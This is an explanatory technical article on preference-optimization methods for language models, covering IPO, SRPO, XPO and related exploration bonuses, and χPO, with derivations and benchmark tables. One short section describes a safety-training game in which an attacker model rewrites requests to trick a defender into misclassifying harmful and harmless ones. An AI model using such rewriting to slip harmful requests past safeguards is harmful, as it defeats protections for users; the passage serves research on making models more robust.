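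IPO's average update also matches that of self-play in the game with KL penalties, up to a constant factor, if the two responses are independent samples from π and are held fixed while computing the gradient. The IPO loss expands to gap² − gap/β, plus a constant. Reducing the second term raises the probability of responses with a high win rate against π, and reducing the first pulls π toward the reference policy exactly as a KL penalty would. Training on fresh samples therefore limits how far π moves from the reference policy, which offline IPO fails to do.

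Online DPO lacks this connection to the game. With two responses, its solution differs from the game's equilibrium unless annotators are evenly split. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO.

Because online IPO is self-play, it may also circle around the equilibrium. IPO-MD adopts Nash-MD's remedy and samples both responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies. With a weight of 0 on the reference policy, it is online IPO, and with a weight of 1, it trains against the reference policy alone. When IPO-MD converges at a weight between these, the mixture, rather than the trained policy, is the equilibrium of a game with a somewhat stronger KL penalty. At a weight of 0.25, for instance, the penalty coefficient β is a third larger.

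The DeepMind team compared these methods on summarization. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained policies with 770 million parameters to summarize news articles, using the preference model to label new pairs of summaries. The preference model gave a probability for each pair, so narrow wins counted less than clear ones. The team tried five values of β for each method, trained the best version three times with different random seeds, and had PaLM 2 compare summaries for 2,000 prompts for each pairing of runs. All the methods were online, including SLiC, a relative of DPO with a hinge loss. The table shows the average share of comparisons won by the method on the left.

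| | IPO-MD | DPO | SLiC | Nash-MD | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | – | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | 40.0% | – | 49.3% | 52.0% | 72.7% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the other methods. The margins over RLHF are inflated because the team used the RLHF model from step 10,000, then chose the checkpoint of each other method that did best against it, from up to 30,000 steps of training.

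These results don't show that aiming for an equilibrium helps, because Nash-MD also aims for one and used the same preference model, yet did no better than DPO. Unlike Nash-MD, online IPO updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can make the gradient less noisy. Self-play lost to Nash-MD in the first experiment but, in the form of online IPO, beat it in the second. Munos and colleagues suggest that tuning may explain the discrepancy, since they used the same settings for all their game-based methods, while the later work tuned each one separately.

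### SRPO: an answerer and an improver

Online methods have to generate text throughout training. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, SRPO, that also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but learns from a fixed set of preference pairs instead. The researchers worked at Cohere, which later used SRPO in training its Command A models. One of them, Azar, had also led the IPO paper.

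SRPO involves two policies. The answerer, π, responds to the prompt. The improver, q, sees the prompt and an answer y, and writes a revision y′. The improver tries to maximise, and the answerer to minimise, the quantity

average of P(y′ beats y) − β × KL(q ‖ q_ref) + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The improver is trained to produce revisions that beat the original, and the answerer is trained to produce answers that are hard to improve. Each is also penalized for diverging from its reference policy.

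Problems of this kind usually require alternating between the two players, but here both solutions have a formula. For a given answer y, the improver faces the familiar RLHF objective with P(y′ beats y) as the reward, so

q(y′ | y) = q_ref(y′ | y) × e^(P(y′ beats y)/β) / Z(y).

The improver's best achievable score is β log Z(y), where the normalising sum Z(y) is larger for answers that are easier to improve. The answerer therefore also has an RLHF objective, with −β log Z(y) as the reward, and its solution is proportional to π_ref(y)/Z(y).

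Taking logarithms of both solutions and eliminating Z(y) gives

P(y′ beats y)/β = log[q(y′ | y)/q_ref(y′ | y)] − log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + constant.

The constant is the same for every pair of responses to a prompt. Writing the equation again with y and y′ exchanged, and subtracting, removes it. As with IPO, a single label can stand in for the unknown probability in a squared loss. The result is the average over preference pairs of

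(gap + revision gap − 1/β)².

Here the gap is the answerer's usual log-ratio gap. The revision gap compares the improver's two revisions, loser to winner and winner to loser, and equals log[q(winner | loser)/q_ref(winner | loser)] − log[q(loser | winner)/q_ref(loser | winner)]. Choi and colleagues add a second squared loss that trains only the improver to favour the winner, whichever response it is shown. In practice, one language model plays both roles, and its prompt includes the earlier answer when it acts as the improver.

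Choi and colleagues point out that if the improver weren't given the answer, this would be the problem that Nash-MD solves. Giving it the answer makes the formulas possible but changes the solution. In the cycle of A, B and C, an improver given any answer can pick the response that beats that answer two times in three. Without KL penalties, every answer is equally easy to improve, so SRPO's objective doesn't favor an even mixture over always answering A. SRPO therefore works without the Bradley–Terry assumption but does not in general find the unbeatable policy.

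SRPO's main theoretical advantage is that neither of its formulas contains the policy that generated the data. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, one of which beats the other two 70% and 75% of the time. DPO, IPO and SRPO all favoured that response when the three appeared equally often in the data. When 70% of the sampled responses were the weakest one, DPO and IPO switched to the response that beats the weakest 99% of the time, while SRPO kept its original choice.

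### How SRPO performed

For the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 93,000 preference pairs of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with ones written by people. On other Reddit posts, SRPO's summaries improved with revision and were best after the fourth revision, when they did modestly better than DPO's and IPO's. On news articles, which the training data did not include, SRPO won 90% of comparisons after five revisions, 15 percentage points more than DPO. DPO's and IPO's summaries did not improve with revision.

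The theory predicts SRPO's wider lead on unfamiliar text, but much of that lead comes from revision. SRPO was the only method Choi and colleagues trained to revise, and a summary revised five times takes six rounds of generation. They also found that training with the improver's loss alone nearly matched the full method, while the joint loss derived above was not enough by itself. Training a model to revise may therefore explain more of the gain than the min-max problem does.

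A second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 64,000 general preference pairs, with settings tuned for each method, and tested it on the 500 difficult prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Without revision, SRPO beat DPO in 53.7% of direct comparisons and IPO in 51.1%, which is indistinguishable from a tie with only 500 prompts. After each model revised its answers once, the figures were 67.5% and 57.5%. SRPO's win rate against Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model peaked at 56% and fell with further revisions.

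### The cost of generality

SRPO's formulas assume that the preference probabilities are known, but a developer has to estimate them from data. Huang and colleagues prove that this is fundamentally harder without the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a suitable offline algorithm can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. No algorithm can guarantee this for general preferences.

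Their proof uses four responses, a, b, c and d, and two possible worlds. In both worlds, annotators are evenly split on every comparison among a, b and c. The worlds differ only in how often annotators prefer each of these responses to d.

| Comparison | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a against d | tie | d always wins |
| b against d | d always wins | tie |
| c against d | c always wins | d always wins |

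Always answering a is unbeatable in world 1, and always answering b is unbeatable in world 2. If the reference policy gives a and b with probability 0.5 each, both unbeatable policies have a coverage ratio of 2, which is excellent. But because the data never contain c or d, the data look the same in both worlds, and no amount of data reveals whether a or b is safe. Answering d doesn't help, because c always beats it in world 1. Huang and colleagues show that for any algorithm, there is a world in which some other policy beats the trained policy at least 53% of the time on average.

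A Bradley–Terry reward rules this situation out, because if a and b tie, they have equal rewards and must do equally well against d. With general preferences, the quality of a response depends on which responses it is compared with, including responses that appear nowhere in the data.

The example does not carry over directly to the game with KL penalties, where a rival that answered d would incur an infinite penalty. But if the reference policy gave d a tiny probability, the penalty would be finite, and a limited dataset would still usually not include d. Sampling new responses from the policy doesn't solve this problem if the preference model that labels them was trained on a fixed dataset, as it was in both DeepMind experiments.

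Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that works under a stronger condition, roughly that the data cover a near-best rival to whatever policy the algorithm produces. Coverage also limits newer methods. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged, samples responses from it, compares every pair with a preference model and computes an equilibrium among them. Its error bound is the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage coefficient.

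### Safety training as a game

Researchers have since used these losses for games between two different models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, first released in December 2025) describes work at Meta that trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning, trying to make the defender mistake one kind for the other. The defender should help with the harmless requests and steer the harmful ones toward safe information.

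This game is not zero-sum, because Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless request as harmful. If every defender failure counted, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish. They train both models with online DPO or with a version of IPO-MD that samples from a running average of each model's past weights. The defender achieved state-of-the-art results on HarmBench, a benchmark of resistance to harmful requests.

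They use preferences because language models that act as judges are better at comparing two responses than at scoring one, and because DPO and IPO still work with training data that the current model did not write. These reasons have little to do with cyclic preferences, and their DPO version even keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

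## Why add an exploration bonus to online DPO?

Online DPO can't learn from a good response that the current model never produces. In May 2024, Xie and colleagues proposed XPO, which adds a term to the online DPO loss so that the model tries responses its reference policy rarely gives. Two other groups published very similar methods, SELM and VPO, that month.

Xie and colleagues wanted models to go beyond their training data. Checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one, so a model could in principle improve a great deal by repeatedly proposing new answers and learning which ones are correct. But it is unlikely to find a new, correct proof by chance.

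### How long online DPO can fail

The argument uses a single prompt with two responses, A with a reward of 1/2 and B with a reward of 1, so annotators prefer B 62% of the time. The reference policy gives B with probability e^(−1/(8β)). Always answering B raises the reward by 1/2 and incurs a KL penalty of 1/8 for any β, so the best policy answers B nearly every time.

Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.087, online DPO can fail to improve for ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds, with one preference pair per round. During that time its score on the RLHF objective stays at least 1/8 below the best possible.

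| β | Reference probability of B | Rounds without improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | about 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

Training has no signal to learn from until B appears. In the rows with small β, there is about a 37% chance that B has still not appeared after the stated number of rounds, so failure is a serious possibility in this example.

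A smaller β makes it worthwhile to reach responses further from the reference policy, which sampling is worse at finding. The table doesn't show that lowering β in a given training run makes good responses harder to find, because the reference policy changes from row to row.

Values of β this small do occur. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range reported for InstructGPT. But the result is a worst case for a single prompt and doesn't predict how long a real training run would stall. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, and a real run covers thousands of prompts, so what a model learns on one prompt can help it on another.

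### How XPO works

XPO starts from the reference policy with no preference pairs. Each round has three steps.

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Have an annotator mark the preferred response, and add the pair to the collection.
3. Choose as the next policy the one that minimises

sum over all pairs of −log σ(β × gap) + α × sum over all reference samples of log π(y).

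After the last round, the developer keeps the best policy found along the way, for example by testing each one on held-out data.

The sum over pairs is the DPO loss. The sum over reference samples is the exploration bonus, and α sets its strength. Minimising the bonus term lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy, which leaves more probability for all the others. By itself this would work badly, because it lowers the probability of the reference policy's good answers as well as its bad ones. The DPO loss has to counteract this wherever there are comparisons to learn from.

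In the example with A and B, the first pair almost certainly consists of A and A. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so even a tiny α is enough to select one that answers B. The next pair probably compares B from the current policy with A from the reference policy. If B is better, annotators will tend to prefer it, which supports the choice. If B is worse, the DPO loss of a policy that favours B grows with each comparison B loses, until it outweighs the bonus.

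### Why lowering these probabilities is optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is an old principle of reinforcement learning. The learner acts on the most favourable view of the world consistent with its data. If that view is right, the learner earns a high reward; otherwise it gets data that correct the view. Applying this principle usually means estimating how uncertain each reward is, which is very hard for a large neural network. XPO avoids estimating uncertainty by using the formula behind DPO.

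In that formula, a response's reward is β times its log-ratio plus the constant β log Z. This constant is also the highest score on the RLHF objective that any policy can reach with these rewards. Calling it V and rearranging gives, for every response,

V = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Averaging over responses from the reference policy gives

V = average reward of π_ref − β × average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

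We can only learn differences in reward from comparisons, so we can set the reference policy's average reward to zero. V is then the improvement over that average that is possible under the rewards, after subtracting the KL penalty. Since π_ref is fixed, lowering the average of log π(y) over reference samples is the same as raising V.

Every policy implies a set of rewards in this way, and many policies may fit the available comparisons about equally well. Among these, the bonus selects the policy with the most optimistic rewards. That policy typically gives a high reward to responses the reference policy seldom produces, because the comparisons collected so far don't rule that reward out.

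The two-response case also shows how strong the optimism is. Suppose annotators have compared A with B many times and a share p preferred B. DPO alone would settle on rewards that predict a win rate of p for B. With the bonus, the predicted win rate is

p + (α/β) × π(B).

At α = 0.001 and β = 0.02, the trained policy behaves as though B had won up to 5 percentage points more often than it did. In the theory, α/β is proportional to 1/√T for a run of T rounds, so longer runs use less optimism.

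### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best policy XPO finds in T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V_max + R_max) × e^(2R_max) × √(C × log N / T),

ignoring constants and factors that grow logarithmically with T. N is the number of candidate policies, R_max is the largest possible reward, and V_max limits how far candidates can stray from the reference policy, since no log-ratio may exceed V_max/β in size.

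C is the coverability coefficient. It is the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y) over all candidate policies π and responses y, where μ is the data-generating policy that makes this largest ratio as small as possible. Ordinary coverage uses the reference policy in place of μ. In the example at β = 0.01, the reference policy gives B so rarely that the ratio for B is about 268,000. An ideal μ would give A and B half the time each, so the coverability coefficient is at most 2. XPO works without finding μ, as long as such a policy could exist.

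Coverability thus depends on how much the candidate policies differ from one another, not on the reference policy. If every possible response had a candidate that always produced it, C would equal the number of possible responses and the guarantee would be worthless for language models. Xie and colleagues argue that C can be far smaller when the candidates are highly correlated or spread their probability widely.

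The guarantee also requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold and the optimal policy to be among the candidates. It covers token-by-token text generation and any other decision process in which each action has a fixed outcome. XPO must also minimize its loss exactly in every round. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may get stuck, and Xie and colleagues expect this minimization to get harder as β approaches zero, which is where exploration matters most.

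### SELM and VPO

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward model and adds a term to its training objective: the highest reward the model gives to any response. The paper then measures this reward relative to the reference policy's and includes a KL penalty. The same substitution that DPO uses turns this term into XPO's bonus, up to a factor of β in its weight.

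SELM, the tested algorithm, differs more in how it gathers data. For each prompt in an existing preference dataset, it samples one new response, ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset, and keeps the best and the worst of the three. After every iteration, it also replaces the reference policy with the newly trained policy.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adds V directly to the objective. The developer chooses a calibration policy, whose average reward is set to zero, and the bonus lowers the probability of responses from that policy. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the bonus is the same as XPO's. VPO samples both responses from the current policy. When the data are fixed, VPO reverses the sign of the bonus, which turns optimism into pessimism and pulls the policy towards the calibration policy.

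| | XPO | SELM | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared responses | One current, one reference | One current, two from a dataset | Two current |
| Bonus lowers the probability of | Reference samples | Reference samples | Calibration samples |
| Rewards in the guarantee | General | General | Linear in known features |
| Guarantee is exponential in | Largest reward | Largest log-ratio | Largest reward, and that reward divided by β |

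The last row shows the main theoretical difference. VPO's bound contains the factor e^(2C + C/β). Here C limits the size of the rewards and is unrelated to coverability. With C = 1, the factor is about 163,000 at β = 0.1 and about 4 × 10²² at β = 0.02. For rewards of up to 1, XPO's factor is 7.4 at every β.

SELM had no theoretical guarantee until Zhang and colleagues added one using Xie and colleagues' proof technique, and it covers a version closer to XPO than the one they tested. The guarantee assumes a bound on log-ratios rather than rewards. At β = 0.02, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 50, so an exponential dependence on the log-ratio can hide an exponential dependence on 1/β.

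Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object that this kind of bonus has no effect in the form theorists give it. They prove that adding V to reward training under a KL penalty leaves the resulting policies unchanged. The formula for V shows why, since adding the same constant to every reward raises V without changing any predicted preference or the optimal policy. Training can therefore increase the bonus without any exploration.

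However, the version they analyse omits the calibration step, which Cen and colleagues include to remove the arbitrary constant. Li and colleagues also accept that the bonuses used in practice, which act on log π(y), favour rare responses. Their proof is therefore a good reason to calibrate, but it doesn't show that XPO fails to explore.

### When one response nearly always wins

XPO's guarantee still contains the factor e^(2R_max), which is 7.4 when the largest reward is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. The number of rounds required grows with the square of this factor, so it is multiplied by about 55 in the first case and 485 million in the second. A reward difference of 5 is plausible, since it means that annotators prefer one response 99.3% of the time, as they might if one answer is correct and the other is wrong.

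The factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. Increasing a reward difference from 0 to 1 raises the win rate from 50% to 73%, which annotators' choices reveal after relatively few comparisons. Increasing it from 5 to 6 raises the win rate only from 99.3% to 99.8%, which takes a great many comparisons to detect.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out a problem with pairing new responses with reference samples. If the reference policy is poor, any decent response beats its samples, so the comparison doesn't help to tell a decent response from an excellent one.

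Li and Yan turn this into a proof with three responses. With a largest reward of 10, their example looks like this:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Win rate against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 99.98% | – |
| B | 10 | 0.01% | 99.995% |
| C | 8 | 0.01% | 99.97% |

Annotators would prefer B to C 88% of the time, so a few direct comparisons would settle which is better. But one response in each pair comes from the reference policy and is almost always A. B and C both keep beating A, and the policy ends up splitting its answers equally between them. Li and Yan prove that this can last for 10,000 rounds. They establish a probability of only 1 in 64, but that is enough to rule out any guarantee for XPO's sampling scheme whose bound does not grow exponentially with the reward range.

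VPO has a different weakness because it samples both responses from the current policy. In another example, A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, and the reference policy gives all three equally often. The calibration policy mostly gives A. If A is missing from the first pair, B and C look uncertain relative to A, so the bonus favours them. The policy then samples B and C, and annotators compare them only with each other, so the uncertainty relative to A doesn't shrink. Li and Yan show that at β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for 11,000 rounds. Xie and colleagues had warned that sampling both responses from the current policy could cause such failures even when the reference policy has good coverage.

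Xie and colleagues regarded the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues showed in February 2025 that an algorithm can avoid it. Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes:

- The bonus favours a high predicted win rate against the policy that supplies the second response, instead of a high reward.
- That second policy starts as the reference policy, but after a fixed number of rounds SE-POPO replaces it with the improved policy and starts again.

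Each replacement improves the opponent by at least a constant amount of reward where it is still far behind. After about R_max replacements, the opponent is good enough that comparisons are informative again. The required number of samples then grows with the seventh power of R_max. For a largest reward of 5, that is a factor of 78,000, far below 485 million. The main proof assumes that β becomes very small as the number of rounds grows and that preference probabilities are linear in known features. An appendix relaxes the linearity assumption.

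Li and Yan's remedy compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the response it is compared against improves every round. Their bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to the usual √T when β is small, and has no exponential factors. But the bound covers only a single prompt and grows polynomially with the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for a language model. The exponential dependence on reward is therefore avoidable in theory, but XPO would have to change how it samples to avoid it.

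### Results on language models

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example answers. They ran three iterations, each with a large batch of new pairs labelled by a preference model, and compared XPO with iterative DPO, the same procedure without the bonus. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, adjusting for length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

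| | Starting model | Iterative DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.46 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

XPO leads by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the two chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can change such win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these leads could reflect either a small benefit or luck. On GSM8K, DPO scored higher than XPO after the first iteration, 77.79 to 76.57.

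The experiment also departs from the theory. It used β = 0.1, above the range in which the lower bound applies. It sampled both responses from the current model, which Xie and colleagues warn against, and applied the bonus to those responses instead of to reference samples. The bonus was also tiny. At the start of training, the DPO loss acts on each response's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, while α was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. Any advantage in the final model must therefore have come from the first two iterations.

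Another way to explore is to sample more responses. Other researchers trained a model with a similar procedure, using the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, and it scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Their procedure generated four times as many responses as XPO, and their model did better than the XPO model on one benchmark and worse on the other.

Later papers provide some replication because they include XPO and its relatives as baselines. The next table lists these runs alongside the original tests. The first four rows are AlpacaEval 2 scores. The last two are win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts, which Li and colleagues measured with a reward model.

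| Test | DPO | XPO | SELM | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original XPO test, Llama 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | – | – |
| Original SELM test, Llama 3 | 33.17 | – | 34.67 | – |
| Original SELM test, Zephyr | 22.19 | – | 24.25 | – |
| SE-POPO paper, Llama 3 | 36.10 | 38.23 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues' test, Llama 3 | 73.11 | 72.40 | 74.19 | 71.61 |
| Li and colleagues' test, Mistral | 78.42 | 79.71 | 77.56 | 78.57 |

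The AlpacaEval 2 gains all lie between 1.5 and 2.1 points, which is more consistent than would be expected from chance alone. But on held-out prompts, each of the three methods beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. In the SE-POPO paper, XPO also scored slightly lower than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (8.21 against 8.28). A small average benefit seems plausible, but one far smaller than the exponential advantage in the two-response example.

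Chen and colleagues found that XPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's, and they suspect that the bonus itself encourages length. They also tested the choice of opponent separately, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three iterations, the win rate over the starting model was 91.2% when both training responses came from the current model and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. This fits their argument that the model learns little from a weak opponent, and it suggests that pairing the current model with the reference policy, as XPO's theory does, is a poor choice in practice.

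SE-POPO scored 40.12 on AlpacaEval 2, about 2 points higher than XPO. Chen and colleagues ran a simplified version of its bonus because the full version requires sampling from the model during each update, which they found too slow.

### Newer exploration methods

Chat prompts may be a weak test of exploration, since a fine-tuned model already answers most of them decently. Li and colleagues also experimented with 12,000 harder prompts, mathematics problems that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 had failed to solve in two attempts. They formed each preference pair from one correct and one wrong answer. On the AIME 2025 competition, the DPO-trained model solved 23% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, while models trained with three versions of GEB, the bonus Li and colleagues proposed, solved 28% to 29%. On a set of olympiad problems, the figure rose from 58% to 65% to 66%. These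 gains are much larger than those on chat benchmarks, as the theory predicts when good responses are rare, but the experiment didn't include XPO, SELM or VPO.

GEB generalises the earlier bonuses. One version lowers the probability π(y) of reference samples instead of its logarithm. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. In their chat tests, the best version beat DPO by 1.9 points on Llama 3 and 2.6 on Mistral.

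*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes DEPO, which computes its bonus from previously collected comparisons. Earlier methods often compute theirs from averages over the model's own samples, even though training relies mostly on past comparisons. DEPO represents responses as vectors and gives a larger bonus in directions with little data, which is closer to the classical approach of estimating uncertainty. It improved on strong online baselines across several benchmarks.

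A learner can also explore through randomisation instead of optimism. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), randomisation makes the learner optimistic with some constant probability in each round, which is enough to prove that the learner's average shortfall goes to zero. It also avoids the intractable optimisation that some optimistic methods need.

Later work adds exploration to preference games that do not assume the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the standard iterative method for finding an equilibrium can also have an exponential dependence on the KL penalty's strength. The proposed replacement, ENPO, samples from opponents chosen to expose poorly covered parts of the game and uses a pessimistic term to keep the updates stable. Its bound has no such exponential factor, and a practical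 version beat both RLHF and game-based baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of computation.

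## Why replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty?

XPO deals with poorly covered responses by trying them. A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs can't do that, so it is sensible to be pessimistic instead and treat a response as bad until the data show otherwise. The KL penalty was supposed to provide this caution. In a July 2024 paper, revised in February 2025, Huang and colleagues argued that it is too weak and derived χPO, which changes one line of DPO's code.

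Overoptimization may happen because the data contain too little information or because algorithms use the data badly. If a good response never appears in the data, no offline algorithm can learn that it is good. An algorithm could still match the best policy that the data cover, but DPO sometimes fails to do even that.

### Chi-squared divergence

Both penalties depend on the probability ratio z(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). KL is the average of log z(y) over responses drawn from π. The chi-squared divergence is

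D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ × the average of (z(y) − 1)² over responses y drawn from π_ref.

An equivalent formula is easier to compare with KL. Let C(π) be the average of z(y) over responses drawn from π itself. Then D = ½ × (C(π) − 1). The chi-squared divergence therefore depends on the average ratio, while KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm.

Suppose a policy gives response B with probability 10%. If the reference policy gives B once in 1,000 responses, the KL divergence is 0.37 and C(π) is about 11. If the reference policy gives B once in a million, the KL divergence is 1.06 and C(π) is about 10,000. In the second case, a developer would need a thousand times as many pairs to see B equally often. C(π) also rises about a thousandfold, while the KL divergence less than triples.

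### How reward errors grow away from the data

C(π) also limits how much worse a reward model can get when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the model's error on response y, and let ε be its typical size on the data, meaning the root mean square of e(y) over responses from π_ref. Drawing responses from π instead of π_ref multiplies the weight of each response by z(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

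average of |e(y)| under π ≤ √C(π) × ε.

For example, let the reference policy give B with probability 0.001, and let the reward model be exactly right on A but wrong by one point on B. Its typical error on the data is √0.001, or about 0.03, which looks excellent. A policy that always answers B has C(π) = 1,000, and the bound on its error is √1,000 × √0.001 = 1. That is exactly the error it suffers. (Preference pairs reveal only differences in reward, so the full proof applies the same inequality to differences.)

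A penalty on C(π) therefore penalizes the possible damage from reward errors. KL has no such relationship to the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes a separate argument against KL for heavy-tailed errors, where a few rare responses have hugely inflated rewards. If the reference policy gives such a response once in a million times, another policy can give it 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.08, while its chi-squared divergence is 50. If the reward model overrates the response by 1,000 points, giving it that often raises the average score by 10.

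### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

Reinforcement learning theorists call C(π) a concentrability coefficient. They use it to classify algorithms by how many preference pairs each one needs to come within some small distance δ of a target policy π*. Leaving out other factors, the two main cases are

- single-policy concentrability, where the number of pairs grows as C(π*)/δ²,
- all-policy concentrability, where it grows as (the largest C(π) of any candidate policy)/δ².

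In the example with A and B, an algorithm with a single-policy guarantee can easily learn to answer A, however rare B is. An algorithm with only an all-policy guarantee may need a thousand times as much data, because it could mistake B for the better answer.

DPO has only the all-policy kind of guarantee, which is closely related to the global coverage that Song and colleagues showed it needs. *SquareχPO* (2025), a theoretical follow-up to χPO, attributes this limitation to DPO's lack of pessimism. Pessimistic algorithms with single-policy guarantees already existed, but most either required unrealistic assumptions about the model or could not be run faithfully on a language model.

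### Deriving χPO

The obvious plan is to put the chi-squared divergence in the RLHF objective in place of KL and repeat the DPO derivation. DPO works because the optimal policy reveals the reward, up to a constant: r(y) = β log z(y) + constant. For a penalty of the form "average of f(z(y)) over π_ref", the corresponding formula is

r(y) = β × f′(z(y)) + constant,

where f′ is the derivative of f. KL has f(z) = z log z, whose derivative is log z + 1, and this gives DPO. The chi-squared divergence has f(z) = ½(z − 1)², whose derivative is z − 1, so the log-ratio in DPO's loss would become the plain ratio z.

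This fails because the formula holds only if the optimal policy gives every response some probability. A KL penalty ensures this, because the derivative of z log z falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero. The derivative of ½(z − 1)² falls only to −1, so under a chi-squared penalty the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability.

If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1, the formula requires the two ratios to differ by 10. But the ratios must average 1, so they can differ by at most 2, and the optimal policy always gives the better response. Using the formula to calculate the reward difference from this policy gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 instead of 1, so a loss built on the formula could never represent a strong preference.

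Huang and colleagues' solution is to use both penalties. Adding the two functions gives f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is

φ(z) = z + log z.

The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, so the substitution works again. In the two-response example, the worse response keeps a probability of about 0.03%, and the formula returns the true reward difference of 1. The KL part serves only this purpose. Huang and colleagues prove essentially the same guarantee for z + γ log z with any positive weight γ up to 1.

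The χPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

−log σ(β × [φ(z(winner)) − φ(z(loser))]).

The expression in square brackets is DPO's log-ratio gap plus the difference between the two ratios themselves. χPO also clips the value inside σ to between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

### A ceiling on each response's probability

The new term changes how far the optimal policy can raise a response's probability. Ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. Rewards differ by at most R_max, so no response's φ(z) can exceed 1 + R_max/β, which means z can't exceed it either. Under a KL penalty, the same reasoning limits log z to R_max/β. The largest ratios are therefore about

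- 1 + R_max/β for χPO,
- e^(R_max/β) for RLHF and DPO.

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and 22,026. In the first section's example, where the reward model overrates the rare response B, the KL optimum at β = 0.1 gives B a probability of 96%, compared with 0.9% for the χPO optimum.

χPO is just as cautious when B really is better. A policy whose ratios never exceed 11 can do nothing that a developer couldn't do by sampling from the reference policy and discarding responses, keeping about one in 11. Its best result is limited to what such a search could find. Lowering probabilities is a different matter, because the logarithm dominates when z is small, and a response's ratio can fall to around e^(−R_max/β) under either penalty.

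### The guarantee and why it holds

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true average reward of χPO's policy falls short of any target policy π* by at most about

√C(π*) × ε + β × C(π*) + ε²/β, where ε = V_max × e^(2R_max) × √(log N / n).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, N is the number of candidate policies, and V_max limits how large the value inside σ can be before clipping. Choosing β = ε/√C(π*) makes all three terms equal. The shortfall is then proportional to √(C(π*)/n), which is a single-policy guarantee.

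The proof uses the reward implied by the trained policy π̂, which is r̂(y) = β × φ(z(y)). Minimising the χPO loss is the same as fitting r̂ to the preference pairs like an ordinary reward model, so r̂ is accurate on responses from π_ref, with a typical error of about ε. The policy π̂ also exactly maximises the RLHF objective with both penalties when r̂ is the reward, so π* can't score higher than π̂ on that objective.

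π* can therefore beat π̂ in truth only if the score underrates π* or overrates π̂. Leaving out constants, it underrates π* by at most √C(π*) × ε plus the penalty on π*, which is about β × C(π*). It overrates π̂ by at most

√C(π̂) × ε − β × C(π̂).

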